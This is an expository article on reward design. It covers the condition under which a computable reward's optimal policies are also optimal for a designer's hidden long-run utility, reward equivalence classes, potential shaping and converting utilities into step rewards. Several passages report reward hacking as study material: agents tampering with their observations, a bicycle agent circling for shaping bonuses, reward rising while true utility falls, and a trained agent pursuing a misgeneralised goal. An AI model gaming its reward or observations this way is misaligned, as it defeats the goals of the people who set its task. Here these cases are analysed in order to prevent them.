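# Designing a reward function whose optimum matches an unobserved utility over long-run outcomes

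## The design problem and the language it is stated in

Reward design is the task of deciding how an artificial agent's reward depends on what happens. The agent may be a robot, or a language model that edits code. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that supplies most of the vocabulary for this problem, the agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The designer often cares about how things turn out over years, but has to determine the reward much sooner, from whatever instruments and records show at the time.

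In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early example, a hypothetical automatic bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt on a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner wanted a solvent business, but the machine was set to maximize the number of bottles. The design problem is to find a reward that the owner can calculate each week, such that the best way to maximize it is also the best way to run the business in the long run.

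### States, policies and returns

The *world state* is the full condition of the world at one moment, including what no sensor reports. In the factory, it includes the stock in the warehouse, the wear on the machines, and how much customers will want to buy next spring. An *action* is what the agent does at one step, such as setting the number of bottles to make this week. An *observation* is the part or trace of the state that reaches the agent, such as the reading on the production counter. The state and the observation differ in the factory because the controller cannot see next spring's orders, but in some problems they coincide. In Knox's board game example from *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the state is the board configuration, an action is a legal move, and a player can see the whole board.

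A *history* is the running record of observations and actions: the counter shows 900, make 1,000, the counter shows 1,000, make 1,000 again. A *policy* is a rule that tells the agent what to do after each history, for example "make 1,000 bottles unless the warehouse is nearly full". Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat the environment $e$ as the mirror image of a policy. It maps each history to probabilities for the next observation, while the policy $\pi$ maps each history and new observation to probabilities for the next action. The chance of any particular history is then a product:

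$$\Pr(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_n,a_n \mid e,\pi)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} e(o_i\mid o_1,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})\;\pi(a_i\mid o_1,a_1,\dots,o_i).$$

The agent controls only the $\pi$ factors. In this set-up, a goal is a preference among histories and does not appear in the formula. The environment only limits which histories can occur.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a simpler model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, if the warehouse is full and the factory makes 1,000 bottles, the warehouse might be full next week with probability 0.8, whatever happened last year. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP by its states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and planning horizon, and calls an MDP without its reward function a "world model". The paper also points out that the formalism defines optimal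 behaviour for a given reward but does not specify where the reward comes from.

The *return* is the total reward over time, which can be calculated in several ways. If a controller earns a reward of 10 every week forever, the plain sum is infinite and the average is 10 a week. If each week counts for 0.9 of the week before, the discounted sum is 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. Since the future is uncertain, agents compare policies by *expected value*, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. A policy that returns 100 with probability 0.7 and 20 with probability 0.3 has an expected return of 76.

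The designer's *utility* $u$ assigns a number to each way the world may turn out. The assumption that a single number suffices is substantive, though familiar. Bowling and colleagues restate von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical theorem that if preferences over gambles satisfy four conditions (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles in the same order. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit. Completeness is demanding for a real designer, who must either prefer one of any two prospects or be indifferent between them. Philosophers have doubted that virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared in this way.

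### The alignment condition

Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and $J_u(\pi)$ for its expected utility in the same environment. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of rewards that the designer can compute from available information. If two courses of events leave the same record in the designer's hands, every reward in $\mathcal{R}$ pays the same for both, even where $u$ does not. The problem is to find an $r$ in $\mathcal{R}$ with

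$$\varnothing \neq \arg\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi} J_u(\pi),$$

where $\arg\max$ stands for the set of policies that reach the highest value. In words: at least one policy is best for the reward, and every policy that is best for the reward is also best for the utility. This is the *alignment condition*.

Some best policy must exist, because otherwise a useless reward could pass. Suppose the agent may shut the factory in any month and receives a reward of $n$ for shutting it in month $n$. Whichever month it plans to shut the factory, a later one would give a larger reward, so no policy is optimal. The set of optimal policies is then empty, and this reward would pass because the empty set is contained in every set.

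The direction of the inclusion matters more. If the condition ran the other way, so that every policy best for $u$ had to be best for $r$, then a constant reward would satisfy it. Under a constant reward all policies tie for first place, the good ones included, and the agent has no reason to pick any of them. Suppose that the bottle factory has just three policies to choose from, with wealth in thousands of pounds and bottles in thousands, both over ten years:

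| Policy | Owner's final wealth (utility) | Constant reward | Bottles made | Bottles sold | Bottles sold minus bottles left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run flat out | −100 | 0 | 120 | 70 | 20 |
| Make only what customers order | 50 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Stay shut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paying for bottles made makes the ruinous policy strictly optimal. Paying for bottles sold makes the owner's preferred policy optimal, but running at full speed earns the same reward, and nothing in the reward breaks the tie in the owner's favour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) breaks ties in its model by listing all possible outcome distributions in some fixed order and having the agent take the earliest of those that tie, regardless of what the designer prefers.

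The reward in the last column satisfies the alignment condition even though it ranks running flat out above staying shut, the reverse of the owner's ranking. The condition concerns only which policies rank first, so it is easier to satisfy than full agreement between $r$ and $u$, and some changes to a reward, including potential shaping, leave the best policies unchanged. For the same reason, the condition guarantees nothing about an agent whose policy is second best under $r$. The reward also doesn't have to rank every good policy first. If the owner would be equally happy with two suppliers, a reward that favours one of them is fine.

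A designer who already knows the best policy can give a reward of 1 for each action that policy would take and 0 for any other. Marklund and colleagues call objectives that judge actions directly *deontological* and objectives that judge outcomes *consequentialist*. Training a system to imitate human actions is deontological. But much of the appeal of a capable agent is that it might do what nobody knows how to do. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a designer who rewards an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. The design problem is interesting only when the designer can say something about good outcomes but cannot specify the behaviour that leads to them.

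Whether a reward function works as intended also depends on the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward does well on the terrain she has in mind, but it gives lava an arbitrary value, and when the robot meets lava, it drives in. In a world without lava, her reward leads to the same behaviour as one that penalises lava, so tests there cannot distinguish the two. Following earlier work by Singh and colleagues, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore include the designer's expectations in the definition of a *reward design problem*. It consists of the true reward (the utility), a world model that the designer has in mind, a set of candidate proxies, and a model of how the agent will respond to each proxy.

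The alignment condition holds or fails relative to an environment, so a designer who does not know which environment the agent will face needs it to hold in every environment the agent may meet. Marklund and colleagues model this ignorance by assuming that, given the utility, the proxy is statistically independent of the true environment. The agent, however, chooses its policy with full knowledge of that environment.

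### How a utility can be hidden

The design problem is fairly easy in chess. Van Roy (2025) observes in *Reward Learning* that a player who cares only about winning can write down the whole utility function: 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one, and 0 for everything else. This function is short, it depends only on the board, and its value is known when the game ends. Utilities over long-run outcomes tend to lack at least one of these properties, and the designer's utility can then be inaccessible in several ways.

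The utility function may never have been written down. Van Roy notes that a complex domain can have infinitely many states, so nobody can go through them and assign a value to each. The computer scientist Stuart Russell goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, writing that people cannot necessarily articulate their values and needs. Alice's case is milder, because she would have condemned driving through lava at once if anyone had asked. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains a company's software, where the outcome is the whole future stream of requests, data and test logs. A designer can count the unit tests that pass or fit a reward to human judgements, but either method only approximates preferences that the company has never spelled out.

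Sometimes the designer knows what to measure, but the measurement comes too late. In the bottle factory example, bankruptcy is easy to observe, but it happens after the decisions that caused it, too late for a controller that needs a reward this week. Wiener thought this problem was general because machines work faster than people, who may understand how a machine did its task only long after it has finished.

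Other outcomes are impossible to measure, or measuring them would have intolerable consequences. Wiener's example was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear war. It could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games. Wiener warned that if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wishes, the machine may well find a policy that wins under those rules but sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

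Finally, the utility may concern things that cannot be stated in terms of sensor readings. The owner cares about customers and debts, while the controller receives counter readings. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traced several problems with reinforcement learning agents to this mismatch. Their objectives are functions of what they observe, so an agent can do well by altering its observations without changing the rest of the world. For example, a controller that can spin the counter by hand can raise the count without making bottles. Hibbard proposed to define utility on the agent's model of the environment instead. This only partly solves the problem, because an agent that learns its own model may represent the world using different concepts from its designer's. Van Roy describes the same obstacle for rewards that a system learns from people. The agent summarises its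 observations in one internal state and the person keeps track of the situation in another, so the learner has to work out both what the person values and which states those values apply to.

These difficulties can occur in any combination. A designer who wants an agent to leave a country better governed in fifty years arguably faces all of them.

### What the agent really optimises

The alignment condition concerns policies that are optimal for $r$, so it matters only if the agent ends up with one. Marklund and colleagues defend this assumption as a description of a very capable agent. For a weaker agent, the best reward may be different. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) studies the optimal reward problem, in which the designer picks the reward that makes a particular, limited agent serve the designer's goals best. Even a designer who could give such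 an agent $u$ itself may do better with a different reward. For example, a controller that plans only one week ahead will not service a machine to protect next month's output unless servicing is itself rewarded.

A trained system, however capable, may also pursue something other than its reward. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay by Vladimir Mikulik based on a 2019 talk, explains why. Training uses the reward to adjust the policy between actions, but the policy does not use the reward when it acts, so any goal it has must have formed during training. Mikulik imagines an agent that earns reward for reaching the exit door in a set of mazes where the door is always red. In new mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects, the agent might reliably head for the red objects, since both "go to doors" and "go to red things" would have earned full reward in training. (Mikulik's "utility" is the goal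 inside the trained system, while $u$ is the designer's utility.) The match between what the designer wants and the reward is usually called *outer alignment*, and the match between the reward and the goal the trained system pursues is called *inner alignment*. The alignment condition concerns outer alignment. Even a proof that a reward satisfies it would not establish inner alignment, as Mikulik stresses. The maze is a thought experiment, and Mikulik concedes that nobody had a good way to define an internal goal precisely.

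### Origins of the problem

Wiener's article describes most of the problem in words. People who use a machine with which they cannot efficiently interfere, Wiener wrote, had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The condition about interference matters because an owner who could watch the factory and correct the reward in time would have a much easier task. Wiener added that an off switch is not enough for this, because the owner also needs information about when to use it. He compared an owner without this information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no signals about where the limbs are, so that the patient cannot stand.

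Daniel Dewey brought the question into the theory of learning agents in 2011. According to Hibbard, Dewey argued that agents with human-designed utility functions will modify their environments to score highly without doing what the designers intended. Dewey proposed value learning instead. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes this as optimising the state of the environment for a true utility function that the agent does not know. The agent estimates that function starting from assumptions that humans supply. Value learning does not solve the problem either. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the possibility that such an agent would drug people to make its job easier.

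The name "reward engineering" comes from a paper Dewey gave at AAAI's 2014 symposium *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*. Dewey's principle was that designing rewards becomes more important and more difficult as learning systems become more general and autonomous.

Paul Christiano, who adopted the name and proposed solutions that rely on an evaluator smarter than the agent, posed the problem as a challenge in *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*. Suppose someone has a good algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning, in which each episode of interaction ends in a single numerical reward. Could they use it to build an AI that is safe and useful? Christiano argues that this assumes little, because almost any algorithm that performs well across a range of real environments could also perform well at episodic reinforcement learning. A strong agent of this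 kind could probably acquire resources and influence, but Christiano worried that nobody knew how to build one that would eventually use them in a way its owners would like.

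## When two objectives have the same best policies

The alignment condition is one kind of agreement between a reward $r$ and a utility $u$. There are weaker and stronger kinds, and people who call two objectives equivalent do not always mean the same one. From weak to strong:

1. At least one policy is optimal for both: $\arg\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\cap\arg\max_\pi J_u(\pi)\neq\varnothing$.
2. Both have the same set of optimal policies: $\arg\max_\pi J_r(\pi)=\arg\max_\pi J_u(\pi)$.
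3. Both rank all policies in the same order: $J_r(\pi)\ge J_r(\pi')$ exactly when $J_u(\pi)\ge J_u(\pi')$.
4. One of these relations holds in every environment, whatever the transition probabilities.

In the bottle factory, a reward for bottles sold has at least one optimal policy in common with the owner's wealth, but the two sets of optimal policies differ. A reward for bottles sold minus bottles left over has the same optimal policies as the owner's wealth but ranks the other policies incorrectly. Alignment requires every policy that is optimal for $r$ to be optimal for $u$, though $r$ may leave out some of $u$'s optimal policies. This condition is stricter than sharing one optimal policy and weaker than having the same set.

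### The right optimum with the wrong ranking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose that a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, while the robot's reward is 1 for each room. Here are three of its eight policies:

| Rooms cleaned | Utility | Reward |
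|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.5 | 3 |
| Kitchen only | 3 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2.5 | 2 |

Cleaning all three rooms maximizes both the reward and the owner's utility, so the reward satisfies the alignment condition. But the reward ranks cleaning the two upstairs rooms above cleaning only the kitchen, and the owner's utility ranks them the opposite way. If the battery lasts long enough for the kitchen or the two upstairs rooms, but not all three, the robot cleans upstairs. The owner loses only 0.5 in utility, but the alignment condition doesn't limit the loss. If a clean kitchen were worth 300 to the owner, the reward would still have the right optimum, and the owner would lose 297.5 when the robot cleaned upstairs instead.

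Practical learning algorithms often come with no guarantee of finding the best policy, and may stop at a mediocre one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies, which is a much stronger requirement than preserving only the best ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that unless an environment has just one state and two actions, some pair of rewards has the same optimal policies but ranks the other policies differently.

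Two objectives can rank outcomes in the same order and still have different best policies. In *ARCANE*, Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2026) study a language model that writes scoring rubrics for other AI agents on behalf of a stakeholder. They define a system as "functionally aligned" if its proxy ranks the agents' possible outputs in the same order as the stakeholder's hidden utility, and note that optimising such a proxy gives the same best policy. This is true if an agent can choose its output directly, but it can fail if the agent only influences the odds. Suppose a project can end in failure, modest success or great success, with utilities 0, 6 and 10 and rewards 0, 2 and 10, so that both rank the outcomes in the same order. A cautious plan that guarantees modest success has utility 6 and reward 2. A bold plan with even odds of great success and failure has an expected utility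 and an expected reward of 5, so the reward favours the bold plan even though the cautious one has higher expected utility. To rank policies as the utility does, a reward has to rank gambles the same way, which depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

### Policies as points in a polytope

Geometry makes it easier to see how much freedom each relation leaves. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

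$$\eta^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, such as the 0.9 in the earlier example of weekly rewards. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the expected return is the reward for each pair multiplied by how often the pair occurs:

$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,\eta^\pi(s,a).$$

So the expected return is a linear function of the occupancy measure. (If the reward also depends on the next state, we first average it over next states.) The expected utility is also linear if the utility is a sum of values collected at each step, but a utility over long-run outcomes may not have this form.

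A table of frequencies is possible only if the visits to each state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it, and no frequency is negative. These constraints are linear, so the feasible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a polygon or a cube. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that this polytope is the convex hull of the points that belong to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Its corners therefore belong to deterministic policies, and the points between them belong to policies that randomise. For finite MDPs, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, one can find an optimal policy by first finding the occupancy measure with the highest return. This is a linear programming problem. In each state, the optimal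 policy then takes each action in proportion to its share of the visits.

In an example of Van Roy's, an agent starts in a common state. Each time it tries to move on, it reaches an intermediate state with probability $\varepsilon=1/15$. From there it can move to a goal, after which it returns to the common state. It can also stay in the common or intermediate state indefinitely. Each step has utility 0 in the common state, −1 in the intermediate state and 20 at the goal, and the agent maximises average utility per step. An agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Its average utility is therefore (−1 + 20)/17, or about 1.12.

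Each policy can be plotted as a point, with the share of time the agent spends in the intermediate state on the horizontal axis and the share it spends at the goal on the vertical axis. The feasible points form a triangle with corners at (0, 0) for staying in the common state, (1, 0) for staying in the intermediate state, and (1/17, 1/17) for always moving. The triangle is very flat because no policy can spend more than 1/17 of the time at the goal. An objective that gives zero reward in the common state can be drawn as an arrow whose components are the rewards in the intermediate state and at the goal. The utility is the arrow (−1, 20), which points about 3 degrees to the left of straight up. The best policy is the corner that lies furthest in the arrow's direction.

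For the upper corner to be best, the arrow must lie between the perpendiculars to the two edges that meet there. These perpendiculars point 45 degrees to the left of vertical and 3.6 degrees to the right, and the wedge between them is the *normal cone* of the corner. A reward of 1 in the intermediate state and 20 at the goal gives an arrow 2.9 degrees to the right, so it lies in the same wedge as the utility and has the same optimum. If the intermediate reward is 2 instead, the arrow points 5.7 degrees to the right, outside the wedge. The best corner is then (1, 0), where the agent stays in the intermediate state forever and earns a utility of −1 per step, the lowest of any policy.

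Two objectives share an optimal policy when their arrows lie in the normal cone of the same corner. If both arrows lie strictly inside the cone, the objectives have the same unique optimum. An arrow on the border is perpendicular to an edge, and every policy on that edge is optimal. A reward on the border therefore shares an optimum with a utility inside the cone but fails the alignment condition. Karwowski and colleagues prove that two objectives rank all policies the same way only if the angle between their arrows is zero after projection onto the space in which the polytope lies. In the example, a designer can choose any direction in a wedge of nearly 49 degrees to get the right optimum, but only one direction gives the right ranking.

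The picture also explains why an agent in training often does better by the designer's standards at first and then worse. Suppose training on the reward (2, 20) starts somewhere inside the triangle and moves the policy in the direction of the reward's arrow. This arrow is less than 9 degrees from the utility's, so utility rises too. Once the policy reaches the upper edge of the triangle, it can still increase the reward by sliding along that edge to the right, but utility then falls all the way to −1. The same kind of drop can happen wherever training reaches an edge along which reward rises while utility falls. Karwowski and colleagues looked for such drops in grid worlds, trees and randomly generated MDPs, using pairs of random rewards as the true objective and the proxy. They found one in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and larger angles between the two objectives tended to go with larger drops.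 Because the rewards were random, the percentage is weak evidence of how often rewards that people write would fail like this.

### Potential shaping

Designers often want to add hints to a reward so that an agent learns faster, but the hints can easily end up changing which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle in the 1990s. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each move has a reward of −1, and each move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat them forever. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this,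 because the pair of steps then totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

Potential shaping is the general form of this remedy. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over the first $T$ steps, the discounted sum of the added terms is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

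The sum telescopes: each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If $\gamma<1$ and there are finitely many states, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. Hence, as a lemma in *STARC* (2023) states,

$$J_{r'}(\pi)=J_r(\pi)-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

The agent's choices don't affect where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount and the whole ranking is unchanged. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, one room has potential 10, and everywhere else has potential 0. An agent that walks into the room from outside gets a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9, but later penalties cancel it whether the agent leaves or stays. If it leaves at the next step, it gets a penalty of 10, which is 9 when discounted to the step when it entered. If it stays forever, it gets a penalty of 1 at every step, and the discounted total is 0.9 + 0.81 + …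 = 9.

Without discounting, the term $\Phi(s_T)$ doesn't shrink, so all episodes have to end at the same potential. Otherwise an agent could increase its total reward by choosing where to stop.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), as presented in Klassen's slides, showed that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that any other transformation, except multiplying the reward by a positive constant, may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer assumes more about the environment. Roughly, if an added bonus is not a change in potential, there are two routes from some state to the same end along which the bonuses add up to different amounts. If the agent must choose between these routes and the original reward is slightly higher on the one with the smaller bonus, the bonus reverses the agent's choice.

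According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had the first half of the result in 1975, before the paper appeared, and the converse relied on an assumption that the transition dynamics are "complete". *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) strengthened the converse by treating potential shaping as a gradient, like the slope of a hill, where a walker who returns to the starting point by any route has gained no height.

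Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another reason why shaping is harmless. Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate, or Q-value, of the return from each action. Wiewiora proves that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but takes its initial Q-values from the potential. The potential is therefore a first guess about which states are promising, and a good guess speeds up learning. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the best return obtainable from each state. This works only because the agent is rewarded with the change in value. Rewarding it with the value itself at each step can make a different policy optimal, as the bonus for the intermediate state did in Van Roy's example.

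### Which differences are harmless

Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. If the environment is fixed, $r$ and $u$ can differ in more ways and still have the same optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues classify these differences for finite MDPs.

One kind of change moves reward between the possible next states without changing the average. Suppose that after a certain order the warehouse will be full with probability 0.8. A reward of 10 in either case has the same expected value as a reward of 5 if the warehouse is full and 30 if it isn't, since 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10. This is called *S′-redistribution*, after the symbol for the next state. It also includes any change to the reward for transitions that never happen. This is why Alice's arbitrary value for lava was harmless as long as her robot had no lava to drive into.

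The largest class is that of *optimality-preserving transformations*. To build one, pick any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state as its new value. Then choose rewards so that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,S')+\gamma\Psi(S')\big]\le\Psi(s),$$

with equality exactly when action $a$ is optimal for $u$ in state $s$. In words, the best actions earn just enough to justify the new value of the state, and all others fall short by any amount. For example, take a reward of 1 for each action that is optimal for $u$ and 0 for any other, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a value of 10 everywhere. An optimal action gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and any other gives 9. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same set of optimal policies precisely when they differ by a transformation of this kind. The alignment condition is a little looser. It is enough that in each state at least one action that is optimal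 for $u$ reaches equality, and that no other action does.

Skalse and Abate supply the corresponding results for rankings:

| What $r$ and $u$ have in common | How they may differ |
|---|---|
| Same optimal policies in one environment | Any optimality-preserving transformation |
| Same ranking of policies in one environment | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution, multiplication by a positive constant |
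| Same ranking of policies in every environment | Potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant |

With two states and two actions, a reward that depends on state and action is a vector of four numbers, but the polytope has only two dimensions. Karwowski and colleagues show that the directions perpendicular to the polytope are exactly the expected changes in potential. Adding a potential therefore leaves the reward vector's projection onto the polytope's plane unchanged, which is consistent with the results above.

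A designer can use the classification to tell which errors in a reward are harmless, and the same results limit how much an observer can learn about a reward from behaviour. But the classification doesn't give a method for finding $r$, because every class in it starts from $u$ or from the actions that are optimal for $u$. The bottom row is also discouraging for a designer who doesn't know where the agent will end up, because if the ranking has to be right everywhere, $r$ must be $u$ itself, rescaled and with a potential added.

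### When the environment changes

In Van Roy's example, a reward of 1 in the intermediate state and 20 at the goal had the right optimum. Suppose that the way out of the common state becomes harder, so that $\varepsilon$ falls from 1/15 to 1/100, and the reward stays the same:

| Chance of leaving the common state | Policy | Average reward | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | Always move | 1.24 | 1.12 |
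| 1/15 | Stay in the intermediate state | 1 | −1 |
| 1/100 | Always move | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 1/100 | Stay in the intermediate state | 1 | −1 |

Always moving still gives the highest utility, but the worst policy now earns the most reward. The arrows have not moved, but the triangle is flatter, and the right-hand border of the wedge has moved from 3.6 degrees to 0.6 degrees from the vertical, past the reward's arrow. As with Alice's robot, tests in the first environment would not have revealed the problem.

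Even a reward that ranks every policy correctly in one environment can fail in another. If the right reward in the warehouse example is always 10, a reward of 20,210 when the warehouse is full and −80,790 when it isn't has the same average if the chance of a full warehouse is 0.80. At a chance of 0.79, the average is −1,000. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any two sets of transition probabilities, there is a reward that is equivalent to the true one under the first set and has any chosen expected values under the second, for every state and action where the two sets differ, however slightly.

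This is a worst case, and few designers would write down a reward of −80,790 by accident. A reward that a system infers from an expert's behaviour is more of a concern. In the first environment the best behaviour is the same under both rewards, so demonstrations there cannot distinguish them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues also show that asking people to compare particular courses of events can reveal the difference. Under the right reward, a week that ends with a full warehouse is worth the same as one that doesn't, while under the other reward it is worth far more. The theorem also depends on rewards that vary with the next state. Skalse and Abate note that if rewards may depend only on the current state and action, there is nothing to redistribute, though this helps only if the true reward has that form too. The restriction is also only a partial cure, since the reward that failed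 in Van Roy's example depends only on the current state. A designer might also add the expected change in potential under the old transition probabilities to the reward for each state and action, and those bonuses would no longer telescope once the probabilities changed.

Changing the discount factor does similar damage, which matters to a designer who cares about the long run. Skalse and Abate prove that potential shaping for one discount factor can change the optimal policies under another, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. In the earlier example, the bonuses for the room with potential 10 cancelled out at a discount factor of 0.9. With the same reward, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 still receives 9 for walking in, but the penalty of 1 per step for staying now adds up to 99, a net loss of 90. If the designer wants the agent to end up in the room,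 the shaping meant to lead it there now discourages it from entering.

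## Writing a long-run utility as step-by-step reward

Suppose for now that the designer knows $u$ exactly. A utility assigns one number to a whole course of events, but a learning agent needs a reward at every step. The designer must therefore divide the utility among the steps without changing which policies are best.

### Paying for changes in expected utility

If the agent acts for a fixed number of steps $n$, there is a method that always works. Stuart Armstrong sets it out in *Utility versus Reward function*. Pick any policy as a default, and let $V_0(h)$ be the expected utility if the history so far is $h$ and the agent follows the default from then on. Then pay the agent at each step for the change in this number:

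$$r(h_t)=V_0(h_t)-V_0(h_{t-1}).$$

The payments telescope, as in potential shaping, and add up to $V_0(h_n)-V_0(h_0)$. After the last step the agent has nothing left to decide, so $V_0(h_n)$ is the expected utility given the whole history, whatever the default was. Averaging over the histories that a policy $\pi$ can produce gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} r(h_t)\Big]=J_u(\pi)-V_0(h_0).$$

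The last term is the same for every policy, so the reward ranks all policies exactly as $u$ does. This is more than the alignment condition requires.

Take a bottle factory that runs for three months, with money in thousands of pounds. In the first month the controller can build up a stock of bottles, which costs 20. In the second month a large customer places an order with probability 0.5. In the third month the controller can ship the stock, which brings in 100 if there is an order. Unsold stock is worthless, and the utility is the owner's final gain. Here are the monthly rewards under two defaults, neither of which builds any stock:

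| What happens | Final gain | Rewards if the default never ships | Rewards if the default ships when there is an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, order arrives, ship | 80 | −20, 0, 100 | 30, 50, 0 |
| Build, order arrives, don't ship | −20 | −20, 0, 0 | 30, 50, −100 |
| Build, no order | −20 | −20, 0, 0 | 30, −50, 0 |
| Don't build | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Each set of rewards adds up to the final gain, but the timing differs. If the default ships when it can, the controller earns 30 as soon as it builds the stock, because 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 20 = 30. If the default never ships, building the stock looks like a loss until the third month. A short-sighted learner would do much better with the first default.

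Armstrong notes that the equivalence needs exact expected values, and so a perfect estimator of probabilities. But the total reward can be right without one. A designer who wrongly thinks that the order has probability 0.1 would give a reward of −10 for building the stock and then 90 when the order arrives, and the sum is still 80. Errors in the intermediate estimates cancel as long as the final value is right. If the designer has to stop giving rewards before the outcome is known, any error in the last estimate stays in the total. Here, a controller rewarded only for the first month would build nothing.

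### With no last step

If the agent may act forever, Armstrong divides each change in expected utility by $\gamma^t$, so that the discounted sum telescopes in the same way. This works if $u$ "asymptotically ignores the future", meaning that the agent's actions after step $t$ affect $u$ less and less as $t$ grows.

Otherwise, policies with different utilities can earn the same reward, as Armstrong's counterexample shows. An agent has two actions, $a$ and $b$. The utility is 1 if it chooses $a$ forever and 0 if it ever chooses $b$. The default is to choose $b$ every time. Whatever the agent has done so far, the default would choose $b$ next, so the expected utility under the default is always 0. Every reward is therefore 0, even for the policy that always chooses $a$ and has utility 1.

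The construction fails for this utility with that default, but some other rewards work. If the default is to choose $a$ every time, the expected utility is 1 until the first $b$ and 0 afterwards. The agent receives a single penalty of $1/\gamma^t$ at its first $b$, which makes the discounted return equal the utility. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty at step 100 is about 37,600, and it grows without limit. No bounded reward can reproduce this utility, because two histories that agree for a very long time have almost the same discounted return, while their utilities may differ by 1. A bounded reward can still have the right optimum. A penalty of 1 for each $b$ makes "never choose $b$" the only best policy, but an agent that first chooses $b$ after a thousand steps loses almost no reward, even though its utility drops from 1 to 0.

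Rewards can grow without limit even when $u$ ignores the distant future. Suppose choosing $a$ at step $t$ adds $0.95^t$ to the utility. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 then needs a reward of $(0.95/0.9)^t$ for that choice, which is about 223 at step 100. Converting a reward into a utility doesn't cause this problem, because every bounded discounted reward defines a bounded utility.

### Choosing a long-run criterion

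Designers usually keep rewards bounded and choose among three ways of judging the long run:

$$\text{discounted: }\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]\qquad\text{average: }\liminf_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}r_t\Big]\qquad\text{terminal-state: }\mathbb{E}\big[u(s_T)\big]$$

The terminal-state criterion depends only on the state at a final time $T$, as in chess. The average criterion uses a lower limit because a running average may never converge.

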